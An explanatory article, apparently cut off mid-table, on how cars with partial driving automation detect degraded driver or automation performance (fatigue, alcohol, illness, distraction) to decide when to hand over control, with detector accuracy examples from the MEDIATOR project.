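# Markers of degraded driver and automation performance as triggers for handover in driving

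## What is a handover of control, and what is a marker of degraded performance?

A handover of control is a transfer of the driving task between a human driver and a car's driving automation, in either direction. Any car that drives itself for only part of a trip depends on handovers, and its designers must decide when one should happen. One way is to look for markers, which are observable signs that the performance of the driver or the automation has degraded or is about to. Eyelids that stay closed too long are a marker of a tired driver, and a steering system that switches itself off is a marker of automation that cannot handle the situation. Researchers have studied driver markers for decades, at first to warn people who were driving by hand. In cars, using markers from both the driver and the automation to decide who should drive is a more recent idea.

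### One drive at three levels of automation

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway, and its driver has been reading for ten minutes when heavy rain starts. Water on the road and the camera lenses makes the lane markings hard to detect, and the automation will soon be unable to steer safely. What should happen next depends on the kind of automation.

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car may pass through several levels in a single trip. Handovers matter most at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

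At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, so the driver in the example should not have been reading. In SAE International's terms she is still the driver, because a level describes the role that the design expects of a person, regardless of how well the person performs it. Likewise, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

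At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may read a book as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather for which its developers designed the feature. Heavy rain may be outside that domain, in which case the car issues a takeover request (regulations call it a transition demand). This signals that the driver must stop reading and take control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when the traffic clears, when the motorway is about to end or when a snowstorm occurs. A map can show the end of the motorway miles ahead, but a snowstorm or a cloudburst may leave much less time for the handover.

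At Level 4 (high automation), the car needs no driver as a fallback within its domain. If the rain becomes too heavy and nobody takes over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, a person prompted to drive must do so to maintain safety at Level 3, but to reach the destination at Level 4.

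Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether safety may depend on a person responding to an alert, but cars at the two levels might behave similarly. In the standard's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* sets out, the person at Level 3 determines whether and how to achieve a minimal risk condition, the state that a minimal risk manoeuvre aims to reach. But the 2021 revision, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, clarified that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback itself and that a Level 4 system may alert the people in the car. Cars at both levels might therefore sound the same alarm and stop if nobody responded.

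### How ready the driver has to be

Much of the work on handovers and markers comes from MEDIATOR, a European research project that ran from May 2019 to April 2023, co-funded by the European Commission and led by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. TU Delft, one of the members, lists twelve partners, including Fiat Chrysler, the safety supplier Autoliv and, from other modes of transport, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and Kongsberg Maritime. The project aimed to build a prototype for Levels 2 to 4 that would assess driver and automation in real time and ensure that the fitter of the two was in control (Christoph, Cleij et al., *Mediating between human driver and automation*, 2019). Aviation and the military had worked on comparable systems for decades. The partners built six prototypes (two driving simulators, a virtual reality set-up, two vehicles and a computer simulation) and evaluated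 them with over 200 participants, according to the European Commission's project record on CORDIS, *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads*.

The project's *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) attaches rough times to the driver's duties. According to the guidelines, a driver at Level 2 must stay alert, watch both the road and the automation, and be able to take control at any instant, even if the automation fails without warning. This is hard to do well because people are poor supervisors of automation, and the more reliable it becomes, the harder they find it to stay vigilant. Ahlström and colleagues therefore suggest that Level 2 driving may place the most stringent requirements on a driver monitoring system, even though the car does much of the driving.

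At Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over within seconds. She may read or answer messages but not sleep, because waking up takes too long. At Level 4 she may get minutes of notice, so she can sleep. These times come from the MEDIATOR project's own driving modes, which match the SAE levels only approximately. The project defined separate modes because SAE Level 4 does not specify how long a driver can stay out of the loop.

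A few minutes may be enough for a sleeper to sit up and face the road, but not enough to make her fit to drive. Ahlström and colleagues report that most effects of sleep inertia, the grogginess and confusion that follow waking, wear off within 30 minutes, and that the duration varies with the sleep stage and with how much sleep the person had before.

The same observation can therefore be a marker at one level of automation and harmless at another. Looking at a book for ten seconds is a clear sign of trouble at Level 2. At Level 3 it is ordinary, permitted behaviour, as long as the driver could still respond to a takeover request. At Level 4 it matters only when a takeover is coming up.

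### Four combinations of fitness

Driver fitness is the driver's ability to drive safely in the present and coming situation, and automation fitness is the automation's ability to do so. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, combine the two into four cases. When both are fit, the driver can choose, and if she prefers to drive, the automation can serve as a backup. When only the driver is fit, for example because heavy rain makes the sensors fail while she is watching the road, she should drive. When only the automation is fit, for example because a phone message has distracted a driver who was driving manually, the automation should take control or offer to. When neither is fit, the car should come to a safe stop. Van Nes and colleagues consider that stop unsatisfactory and want designers to prevent the situation, which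 seems right because a stationary car on a motorway in heavy rain is itself a hazard.

The drive in the example begins with only the automation fit, because the driver is absorbed in a book and so is not fit to drive at that moment, however rested and sober she is. As the rain thickens, automation fitness falls, and unless the driver recovers her own fitness first, neither side is fit. The outcome depends on the automation's predicted time to unfitness and the driver's predicted time to fitness. If the car can predict from a weather service that it will lose the lane markings in two minutes, and the driver needs fifteen seconds to get back into the driving task, the time budget (the time left before she has to be in control) is ample. If a cloudburst leaves only five seconds, the time budget is too short, even if the car has detected her inattention perfectly.

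The four cases are a simplification. Speed control may work while steering does not, in which case van Nes and colleagues count only the steering as unfit. The fitness required also varies with the surroundings, because alertness that is enough on an empty motorway may not be enough at roadworks. They therefore treat the four cases as the corners of a continuous "Fitness Plane", with the driving context as a third dimension.

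### State, performance and marker

To tell which of these cases a car is in, somebody has to assess how fit the driver and the automation are. Discussions of the subject often confuse states, performance and markers. A state is a condition of the driver, such as tiredness, intoxication or inattention. Performance is how well the driver does the task, including how steadily she keeps the lane, whether she detects hazards and how well she manages a takeover. A marker is something a sensor or an observer can register, such as eyelid closure, gaze direction or heart rate.

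States such as fatigue and distraction cannot be observed directly. Ahlström and colleagues define fatigue as a biological drive for recuperative rest, which a camera cannot record. MEDIATOR inferred fatigue from camera images and heart rate, and distraction from gaze direction and activities such as phone use. Either inference can be wrong. A slower and more variable heartbeat may mean that the driver is drowsy or just relaxed, and an eye tracker may register no glance at a pedestrian whom the driver has seen out of the corner of her eye.

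Inferring performance from a driver's state is also unreliable, because a tired driver may drive acceptably for a long time and an alert one may miss a cyclist. Alcohol is an exception. In *On the Assessment of Criteria for Driver Impairment* (2003), Brookhuis and de Waard pointed out that blood alcohol content is measurable and rises with accident risk along a known exponential curve, so lawmakers could set the legal limit at a point on that curve. Fatigue and stress have no equivalent index. Brookhuis and de Waard discussed using alcohol as a benchmark for them, by measuring how badly people drive when just above the legal limit and classing any driving that bad as impaired, whatever the cause. They acknowledged that this method has a weakness, since it assumes that impairment by alcohol is interchangeable with impairment by, say, sleepiness.

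For MEDIATOR, Borowsky, Oron-Gilad and colleagues instead looked for relationships between driver state and driving performance, and used these to set the markers (*Behavioural markers for degraded human performance*). In one of their simulator studies, drivers at Level 2 who had a secondary task identified a hazard with a probability of about 0.54, compared with 0.91 for drivers without one. The secondary task induces the driver state (distraction), and hazard detection is the measure of performance. The marker would be any sign of the secondary task that a sensor can detect, such as eyes turned away from the road. This kind of result is a reason to treat the marker as relevant to safety, at least for the tasks and roads in the simulator.

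The same separation is useful for the automation. Its estimate of the road may become uncertain, its steering may deteriorate, and it may shut itself down or lead the driver to override it. The shutdown and the override are markers. Rain is a factor, meaning a condition that causes automation performance to degrade, rather than a marker or a state. This distinction is useful in practice because a factor can often be forecast before any marker appears.

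### What is lost when the car steers

Much of the older research on driver impairment relied on the movements of the car. A standard measure is weaving, expressed as the standard deviation of lateral position, or how much the car's position in the lane varies. Steering also indicates drowsiness, because drowsy drivers make fewer but larger corrections than alert drivers.

These markers are still useful despite newer technology. Ahlström and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison in which a steering-based method estimated fatigue with 79% accuracy, compared with 55% for a method based on eye closure. Lane position has the further advantage of being both a marker and a direct measure of driving performance. Drifting out of the lane is a sign that something may be wrong with the driver, and it is also the dangerous event that monitoring should prevent.

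Once the automation steers, lane keeping no longer indicates the driver's condition, because the car holds its lane equally well whether the driver is watching, reading or asleep. Collet and Musicant (2019), in *Associating Vehicles Automation With Drivers Functional State Assessment Systems*, make the same point about speed, braking and following distance, which under automation may describe the system's operation rather than the driver's condition. This problem begins below Level 3, because lane-keeping assistance already alters the lateral control on which the measures depend. Ahlström and colleagues therefore limit vehicle-based markers to manual driving, where researchers can still use them to validate other methods.

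The markers that remain during automated driving come mostly from the driver's body and behaviour, including her eyes, face, posture, hands and heart rate. All of them are indirect. At Level 2, the car can at least compare them with how the driver supervises. At Level 3, a driver who is reading shows no driving performance until she takes over, so the car has to use the signs she shows while reading to predict how well she will take over.

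### How to measure whether a detector works

Claims about markers usually include an accuracy figure, which is easy to misread. Suppose researchers divide a set of drives into 1,000 one-minute stretches and use, for example, the drivers' own ratings to classify the driver as sleepy in 100 of them and alert in 900. A hypothetical detector flags 80 of the sleepy minutes and wrongly flags 90 of the alert ones.

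Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it detects, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 80 out of 170, or 47%. (Engineers also use "precision" to mean the repeatability of a sensor's readings.) The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.59.

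For comparison, Ahlström and colleagues write that one of the best-validated fatigue detectors on the market has a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 96%. Those rates come from a study that related its detections to lane departures. The table applies them to the same 1,000 minutes for illustration.

| | Invented detector | Detector with the reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepy minutes flagged | 80 | 23 |
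| Sleepy minutes missed | 20 | 77 |
| Alert minutes flagged | 90 | 36 |
| Alert minutes left alone | 810 | 864 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80% | 23% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Precision | 47% | 39% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Share of all minutes classified correctly | 89.0% | 88.7% |

In the last row the two are practically equal, although one misses almost four times as many sleepy minutes as the other. A device that never gave an alarm would score 90%. Precision depends on how common the state is. If only 10 of the 1,000 minutes were sleepy, the invented detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. Most drivers are alert most of the time, so a test in which half the participants are deprived of sleep will overstate a detector's precision in ordinary driving.

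The F1 score ignores the non-cases that a detector correctly identifies. Its meaning also depends on what the detector is classifying. Borowsky and colleagues reported an F-score of 92.75% for classifying whether a driver's eyes were off the road. This is a good result for a marker, but it does not measure how well the system recognises an inattentive driver, let alone one who would handle a takeover badly.

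Many detectors produce a probability, and their developers choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Researchers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve and summarise it by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The area does not determine where the threshold should lie. Brookhuis and de Waard considered it vital to avoid false alarms, because drivers will not accept a system that wrongly flags them as impaired. They saw that this would severely restrict detection, because the distributions of weaving for drunk and sober drivers overlap. Ahlström and colleagues recommend tuning fatigue detectors so as not to miss drivers at levels 8 and 9 of the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating of sleepiness. The two positions are compatible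 if the response varies with the risk. A needless suggestion to take a break does little harm, but a needless stop on a motorway may do a lot, and so may a takeover request to somebody who is asleep.

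## How can a car tell that its driver is tired, drunk or taken ill?

How a car should respond to a tired driver depends partly on why she is tired. Sleep-related fatigue comes from a lack of sleep, too many hours awake or the low points of the body clock. Task-related fatigue comes from the driving itself, which can demand too much of her, as in dense traffic, or too little, as on an empty, familiar motorway.

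Ahlström and colleagues explain in MEDIATOR's guidelines that each cause has its own remedy. An overloaded driver benefits when automation takes over part of the work. An underloaded driver needs a more varied or demanding task, so the same automation may make her worse. A driver who is short of sleep has to sleep, and changing the task is no substitute.

Underload is a particular risk at Level 2. *Underload on the Road*, a review of vigilance research by McWilliams and Ward (2021), describes how drivers who must watch a monotonous motorway with very little to do respond less well when the automation misses a threat. An extra task can help. In a simulator study by Borowsky and colleagues, drivers who played the memory game Simon while supervising Level 2 automation rated themselves less sleepy than those who did not. But a game also takes attention from the road, and both groups looked at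 hazards less often than manual drivers did. Higher levels of automation allow better remedies: a rest from the task at Level 3 and, if the car allows for grogginess on waking, sleep at Level 4.

A car that detects fatigue also has to identify the cause to choose the right remedy. The same methods measure every form of fatigue, so the car cannot tell from long blinks alone whether a driver is bored or has been up all night. It also needs information such as the time of day, how long she has been driving and perhaps a sleep log from her watch.

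### A motorway study by day and by night

MEDIATOR's best evidence on how sleepiness develops comes from a Swedish road study reported in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021). The study was designed for 89 people to drive four times each, by day and by night, both manually and with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (Lu, Karlsson and colleagues, 2022) uses part of the same data and describes the procedure in detail.

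Each drive covered 180 km of the same motorway, which had a speed limit of 120 km/h. The afternoon drives began at 3 or 5 p.m. and the night drives at 1 or 3 a.m. The researchers had told participants to sleep at least seven hours on each of the three preceding nights and to get up by 9 a.m., so anyone who got up at nine had been awake for at least 16 hours when the night drive began. Participants drove manually and with automation on separate days, in balanced order. A test leader sat in the car with a second set of controls and asked the driver every five minutes for a rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake, 8 means making some effort, and 9 means fighting sleep. The experiment needed the Swedish government's approval, and the researchers cancelled four drives because the drivers had become hazardous.

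Time of day affected sleepiness far more than automation did. At night, drivers rated themselves much sleepier, blinked for longer and had their eyes closed more of the time. Level 2 driving raised the ratings only slightly. It was also associated with longer blinks, smaller pupils, a slower heart rate and more of the slow brain activity that accompanies drowsiness. Most of the increase in sleepiness with Level 2 occurred at night, and it had little or no effect in the afternoon.

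Lu and colleagues kept only the data from the 43 drivers with usable heart recordings from all four drives, which gave 3,230 five-minute intervals. Drivers rated themselves 8 or 9 in 545 of these intervals, 19 by day and 526 by night. Of the 545, 265 came from manual driving and 280 from Level 2.

The Swedish drivers were in better condition than many people on the road, because the researchers had excluded anyone with a sleep disorder and asked the rest to sleep well beforehand. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, by contrast, participants followed their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier when supervising a self-driving vehicle than when driving manually, and slow rolling eye movements, a sign of approaching sleep, appeared sooner and more often. After supervising, they also reacted more slowly and had more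 lapses in a vigilance test. Music while driving weakened many of these effects but did not remove them. The title suggests that supervision exposes a sleep debt that active driving hides. The Swedish drivers may have had little sleep debt in the afternoon, in which case the reassuring daytime result holds only for people who have slept well.

Level 2 automation is a doubtful way to help a sleepy driver. It keeps the car in its lane, which helps when her eyes are closing, but she still has to supervise it, and it may make her slightly sleepier. The Swedish road study did not establish whether the support outweighs the added sleepiness.

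### Eyelids and blinks

Most driver-monitoring cameras use near-infrared light so that they can film a face in the dark. Many use a wavelength of 940 nanometres, which is invisible to people and less affected by sunlight than the alternative, 850 nanometres. Software finds the face in each image, then the landmarks around the eyes, then the gap between the eyelids. It uses changes in this gap to calculate how often the driver blinks, how long each blink lasts and PERCLOS, the percentage of a given period during which the driver's eyes are closed. Cellini et al. (2023) consider PERCLOS probably the most informative behavioural measure of sleepiness. In their driving-simulator study, one night of less than five hours' sleep affected both objective and self-rated sleepiness.

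In a simplified example with invented numbers, a driver blinks 15 times a minute, and each blink closes her eyes for 0.2 seconds. Her eyes are closed for 3 seconds of each minute, so PERCLOS is 5%. If each blink lengthens to 0.4 seconds, PERCLOS doubles to 10%. If she instead blinks normally but falls asleep once for 3 seconds, PERCLOS measured over that minute also rises to 10%. Measured over five minutes, it rises only to 6%, although at 120 km/h the car travels 100 metres while she sleeps.

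Averaging eyelid measures over a long period suits the gradual onset of fatigue but can hide a microsleep, a lapse into sleep that lasts a few seconds. Short averages can mislead because a minute of slow blinking may not be a sign of fatigue. *Eye-blink parameters detect on-road track-driving impairment following severe sleep deprivation* (Soleimanloo, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of 12 people who drove on a track for two hours, once after a normal night's sleep and once after 32 to 34 hours awake. The link between eyelid measures and leaving the lane was stronger over periods of 5 to 15 minutes. A practical system needs both a slow estimate of fatigue and a fast rule that treats any long eyelid closure as sleep.

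The camera also has to see the eyes. Strong sun makes drivers squint, some sunglasses block infrared light, and a book or laptop can hide the face. When a driver looks down, the camera may see only her eyelids. This is a particular problem at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to read, because a driver reading something in her lap may look much like one who has nodded off. Even when the camera sees the eyes clearly, the cause can be uncertain. Developers told Ahlström and colleagues that slow eye movements and long closures can come from mental load or alcohol as well as tiredness.

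### Heartbeats

Heart rate is a useful measure in automated driving because it does not depend on where the driver is looking. As a driver falls asleep, the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body, slows the heart and makes its rhythm less regular. If the driver fights sleep, the sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action, also becomes active. The pattern is therefore mixed, and studies have disagreed about some details.

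Lu and colleagues recorded the intervals between heartbeats with a consumer chest band, removed implausible values and summarised each five-minute stretch in several numbers. For example, four successive intervals of 900, 940, 880 and 920 milliseconds have a mean of 910 milliseconds, equivalent to 66 beats per minute, and a standard deviation of about 26 milliseconds, which measures overall variability. The root mean square of the successive differences (40, −60 and 40) is about 48 milliseconds and measures variation from beat to beat. In the road study, drivers' hearts beat more slowly and more variably when they rated themselves 8 or 9. Automation made no significant difference to this relationship, which is encouraging for a marker meant to work with or without automation.

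Lu and colleagues turned these numbers into a decision using AdaBoost, a method that builds a series of simple decision trees and combines their outputs. Each new tree is built with more weight on the intervals that earlier trees got wrong. The researchers trained the classifier on 42 drivers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each driver in turn. The area under the curve was 0.69, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One reason is that resting heart rates differ greatly between people. When the researchers also divided each driver's values by her own average from the start of her first afternoon drive, the area rose to 0.76. A baseline of 20 to 60 minutes worked better than a shorter one.

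Time since the start of the drive, used without any heart data, did about as well, with an area of 0.71. Combining it with the personalised heart data and a day-or-night indicator raised the area to 0.88. Some of that gain may be peculiar to the experiment, because everybody drove the same route at fixed hours. Lu and colleagues point out that a rule associating night with sleepiness may also work poorly for shift workers.

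In MEDIATOR's guidelines, the heart-rate detector has an accuracy of 78.9% on drivers who were absent from its training data and 86.5% on drivers who were included. Lu and colleagues' paper gives the same two figures different meanings. It attributes the 78.9% to Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020), who tested 30 people during a 45-minute automated ride in a simulator for *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*. They reached 78.9% with an electrocardiogram and 73.4% with a wristband. The 86.5% is Lu and colleagues' own result with a personal baseline. The guidelines also count ratings of 7 and above as sleepy, while Lu and colleagues count only 8 and 9. The guidelines may have repeated another group's figure by mistake, or two detectors may have happened to have the same accuracy.

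Even an accuracy of 86.5% is only slightly better than always guessing that the driver is not severely sleepy. That guess would be right 83.1% of the time in Lu and colleagues' data, where drivers were not severely sleepy in 2,685 of the 3,230 intervals.

Measuring heart rate in a car is also a practical problem. For a later road test, the MEDIATOR partners put electrodes in the steering wheel. These gave fair data while the driver kept both hands on the wheel and steered gently, but the signal deteriorated when she moved her hands or took them off the wheel. The electrodes are therefore least useful at Levels 3 and 4, where she would have to wear something like a chest strap instead. Ahlström and colleagues expect little gain in accuracy from adding heart rate to a camera system, but it may still be worthwhile because one sensor could keep working when the other loses its signal.

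### Learning one driver's face

MEDIATOR's camera detector works in two stages. The first is a neural network, the same for every driver, that extracts features from video of the face. The second converts those features into either a sleepiness rating or a label of alert or sleepy, and engineers can adapt it to a particular driver. This division is useful because learning to read faces in general takes a lot of data, while learning how one person looks when tired takes much less.

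The detector classified 76% of the test data correctly with a generic second stage and 90% with a personalised one, which was trained on a driver's data from one day and tested on the same driver's data from another. The improvement is plausible, since Ahlström and colleagues cite research that attributes 50% to 95% of the variance to stable differences between people. It was achieved despite the camera's awkward position on the steering column, where the wheel sometimes blocked its view and the faces of very short or very tall drivers were partly out of frame.

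Personalising a detector is harder in a privately owned car than in a study. Each day of the Swedish study included an afternoon drive and a night drive, so one day's data could cover the same person both alert and sleepy, with a rating every five minutes. An owner would have to drive while sleepy, and report it regularly, before her car could learn the difference. A baseline of alert driving is much easier to collect, but it shows only how she looks when rested. Ahlström and colleagues accept that personalisation improves performance but reduces usability and acceptance.

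The project's reports differ on the detector's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimated rating and the driver's own. In 2020 Borowsky and colleagues reported an error of about 0.5 points and an accuracy of about 90% for a preliminary prototype. In 2023 Ahlström and colleagues reported an error of 0.7 points and an accuracy of 90% for the personalised camera model.

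The most likely reason is that the later test was harder. When training and test data come from the same drive, a model can pick up on that day's lighting, clothing or seating position, which makes its measured error smaller than its error in everyday use. The 2023 figure comes from separate days, and Ahlström and colleagues list the need for truly independent test data among the project's lessons. The 2020 figure may therefore have come from an easier test, though this is an inference from their advice. The choice of test can also double the heart-rate detector's error, which the guidelines give as 0.5 for drivers in the training data and 1.0 for other drivers.

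Accuracy could stay at 90% while the error grew because accuracy changes only when an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If a driver rates herself 5 and the detector estimates 3, the error is two points, but both ratings count as "alert". For a handover, the rating is more useful than the yes-or-no answer because a car that detects a rise from 5 to 6 can act before the rating reaches 8. Lu and colleagues' classifier could not track such a rise because it treated every five-minute interval separately.

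### How many alarms would be right?

The commercial detector with a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 96% scored much worse than these prototypes, but it was tested differently. Soleimanloo and colleagues' track study compared its alarms with lane departures, whereas the MEDIATOR detectors were compared with drivers' self-reports. No fatigue detector could match lane departures perfectly, because an alert driver can leave her lane and a very sleepy one can stay in it.

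Suppose a driver is impaired in 50 of 1,000 intervals. The commercial system would catch 23% of the 50, or about 12, and miss the other 38. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the 950 unimpaired intervals, or 38. Fewer than one in four of its roughly 50 alarms would be correct.

The table shows the same calculation for Lu and colleagues' heart-rate classifier with a personal baseline, and for three settings of another heart-rate detector described in a project report from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency.

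| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | 23% | 96% | 12 | 38 | 23% |
| Lu and colleagues | 49.3% | 86.8% | 25 | 125 | 16% |
| Vinnova, cautious setting | 50% | 97% | 25 | 29 | 47% |
| Vinnova, middle setting | 78% | 90% | 39 | 95 | 29% |
| Vinnova, sensitive setting | 95% | 80% | 48 | 190 | 20% |

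The detectors were tested on different drivers and with different definitions of impairment, so the table can't be used to rank them. The three Vinnova rows do show the trade-off a designer faces between catching impairment and avoiding false alarms. The sensitive setting catches almost twice as many impaired intervals as the cautious one, but it gives more than six times as many false alarms.

None of these settings would justify stopping the car on a single alarm, but the car could plan its next handover earlier even if the alarm is wrong half the time. It could also wait for a second sign, such as a drift across the lane marking during manual driving. Manufacturers told Ahlström and colleagues that drivers find a warning more convincing when it coincides with such an event.

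### Drivers as judges of their own sleepiness

Most of these accuracy figures depend on drivers' own ratings, so errors in those ratings can make a detector seem more or less accurate than it is.

The Karolinska scale has a physical basis. According to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, a memoir of the work behind it, the researchers kept people awake until four in the morning and linked their lapses in a visual test to slow rolling eye movements and changes in brain waves. They then built a nine-step scale whose top step was an overpowering sleepiness that anyone could recognise. Lu and colleagues chose 8 and 9 as their sleepy class because earlier studies had clearly tied those ratings to worse driving and to physiological changes.

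Ratings lower on the scale are less dependable. The review *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* cites a study in which 16 women rated themselves eight times a day for three days. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with objective signs such as slower reactions and lapses, so the two shared less than a third of their variation (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

Drivers can also badly misjudge how sleepy they are. Some drivers in the Swedish study rated their sleepiness low while showing obvious signs of it. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System with Robustness to Signal Loss* found that drivers often had a poor sense of their own drowsiness. It therefore averaged each driver's rating with those of two trained observers who watched her face and her driving. This reduces the influence of a single bad judgement, but the observers see many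 of the same outward signs that the detector uses, which may make the detector seem more accurate than it is.

Developers treat fatigue ratings differently, which makes published figures hard to compare. Some count ratings from 6 up as fatigued, others only 8 and 9. Some correct or delete ratings that seem clearly wrong, and some leave out ratings of 6 and 7 when building a two-class system. If they also leave these out of the test, they remove the hardest cases, and the accuracy rises even though the detector hasn't improved. These middle ratings are also the point at which a car would ideally start preparing a handover.

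One developer whom Ahlström and colleagues interviewed argued that driving performance is the only valid measure of fatigue. Because it can't be measured while the car steers itself, the developer proposed finding signs that closely track performance in manual driving and relying on them under automation. This would avoid self-ratings, but it would assume that a sign of poor steering in manual driving also predicts a poor takeover. A driver who has been reading for an hour faces a different task from one who has been steering.

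There is no agreed physical test for drowsiness, so it is uncertain how many road deaths involve a drowsy driver. Ahlström and colleagues cite figures of 1.6% in the United States and about 17% in Australia. The gap is probably due as much to differences in how investigators identify fatigue as to differences in how tired the drivers were.

### Alcohol

Unlike fatigue, alcohol has an agreed physical measure. Breath sensors are reliable, and some cars already have them as part of an alcolock, which prevents the engine from starting if the driver has drunk too much. The sensors need regular maintenance, and alcohol in food or medicine can cause false alarms. Low demand is a bigger obstacle. Manufacturers told Ahlström and colleagues that customers do not want alcolocks, although alcohol plays a part in about a quarter of fatal crashes in Europe.

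An alcolock takes one measurement, before the trip. That makes sense when the person who starts the car will drive it all the way. In a car that drives itself for an hour, the driver could pass the test, drink during the trip and then receive a takeover request.

A camera could in principle check the driver for signs of alcohol throughout the trip. Alcohol makes eye movements slower and less accurate, and the pauses between them longer and more frequent. In 2023 Koch and colleagues combined several measures of eye and head movement to classify drunk driving. Ahlström and colleagues judged the results promising but not yet accurate or reliable enough for use, and wanted tests on more people. Drunkenness is also harder to identify because fatigue, too, keeps the eyes closed for longer.

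As a third approach, manufacturers have been trying to detect when somebody drives as if drunk and let the ordinary safety systems respond. This needs no medical equipment, but it works only while that person is driving.

Before a handover, the car needs to distinguish alcohol from fatigue or distraction because their recovery times are so different. A driver who has been reading may be fit to drive again within seconds, but a drunk driver will stay unfit for hours. Repeating the takeover request will not help a drunk driver, so the car has to finish the trip itself or stop somewhere safe.

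### Sudden illness

A car would need different sensors to diagnose heart attacks, seizures and diabetic emergencies, which have little in common medically. Contactless sensors can pick up some vital signs, but movement disturbs the readings. Developers therefore infer illness from the driver's lack of response. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, treats a driver as unresponsive if she does not look back at the road within 3 seconds of an inattention warning, or if her eyes have been closed or off the road for more than 6 seconds.

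This method cannot tell a seizure from deep sleep, but the car should respond to both in the same way, by staying in its lane and preferably coming to a safe stop. Ahlström and colleagues cite a study that found that sudden illness directly caused about 10% of fatal motor vehicle accidents, mostly through heart and circulatory conditions, so even a crude method could be worth having. The method's main weakness is that it reacts only after the driver has lost control.

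A monitor that relies on gaze may react later at Level 3 than at lower levels of automation, because long glances away from the road are normal there. If a driver loses consciousness while reading, the monitor may not detect it until she fails to answer a takeover request, when some of the time available for taking over has already passed. Posture offers an earlier sign, since a cabin camera can detect that a driver has collapsed or slipped out of view.

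Motion sickness develops more slowly and calls for the opposite response. Researchers are developing models that predict it from the planned route, the person's known sensitivity and signs such as pallor or changes of posture. Active driving reduces it, so if a model predicts that the driver will feel ill on a winding road, the car could suggest that she take over before the bends begin.

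## How can a car tell that its driver is not paying attention?

Fatigue builds up over minutes or hours, but a driver can stop attending to the road within a second and be fully attentive again a moment later. A car therefore has to detect inattention much faster than sleepiness. Its developers also have to decide how much attention is enough. In MEDIATOR's guidelines, Ahlström and colleagues define inattention either as insufficient or no attention to activities critical for safe driving, or as taking in too little information to form and maintain a mental picture of the situation. The second definition is easier to build into a car, because the car can at least check whether the driver has looked where she needed to.

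### Eyes off the road and mind off the road

Distraction is inattention caused by a competing activity. In visual distraction, the driver looks at something other than the road, such as a phone. MEDIATOR's working definition of visual distraction was looking away from the road too often or for too long. In cognitive distraction, the driver thinks about something other than driving, for example while arguing on a hands-free call, but may keep her eyes on the road. In mind wandering, her thoughts drift away from driving without a competing task.

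Automation can encourage inattention. Drivers with too little to do tend to let their minds wander and are more likely to take up another task. Ahlström and colleagues cite research in which drivers with experience of Level 2 systems took up other tasks more often. They also cite research in which drivers looked away from the road more often, and for longer, while the automation was on.

A camera can detect visual distraction fairly directly by tracking where the driver's eyes and head are pointed. Cognitive distraction has only indirect signs, such as the driver's eyes scanning a narrower area. Mind wandering is even harder to detect, because researchers struggle to induce it on demand and to verify afterwards that it happened. Developers told Ahlström and colleagues that systems for detecting mind wandering and cognitive load were not ready for the market in 2023.

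### A buffer of two seconds

MEDIATOR detected distraction with AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* (Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, 2009) describes it as a time buffer that holds at most two seconds. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the part of the view relevant to driving, and refills when she looks back. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, interprets the buffer's level as how much information the driver has about the road.

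The relevant part of the view is the area of the windows inside a circle spanning 90 degrees of visual angle, excluding the mirrors. When the driver glances at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after one second. When she looks back at the road after the buffer has drained, it takes 0.1 seconds to start refilling, because her eyes have to refocus and her mind has to return to the traffic. She counts as fully attentive with 1.8 to 2 seconds in the buffer and as distracted when it is empty.

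Suppose a driver on a motorway is typing an address into the car's screen. Her buffer starts full and drains or refills by one second for every second that passes. The glances in this table are invented.

| Where she looks | For how long | Change in the buffer | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0.9 s | −0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | +0.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | −1.0 s | 0.5 s |
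| Road | 0.4 s | +0.3 s | 0.8 s |
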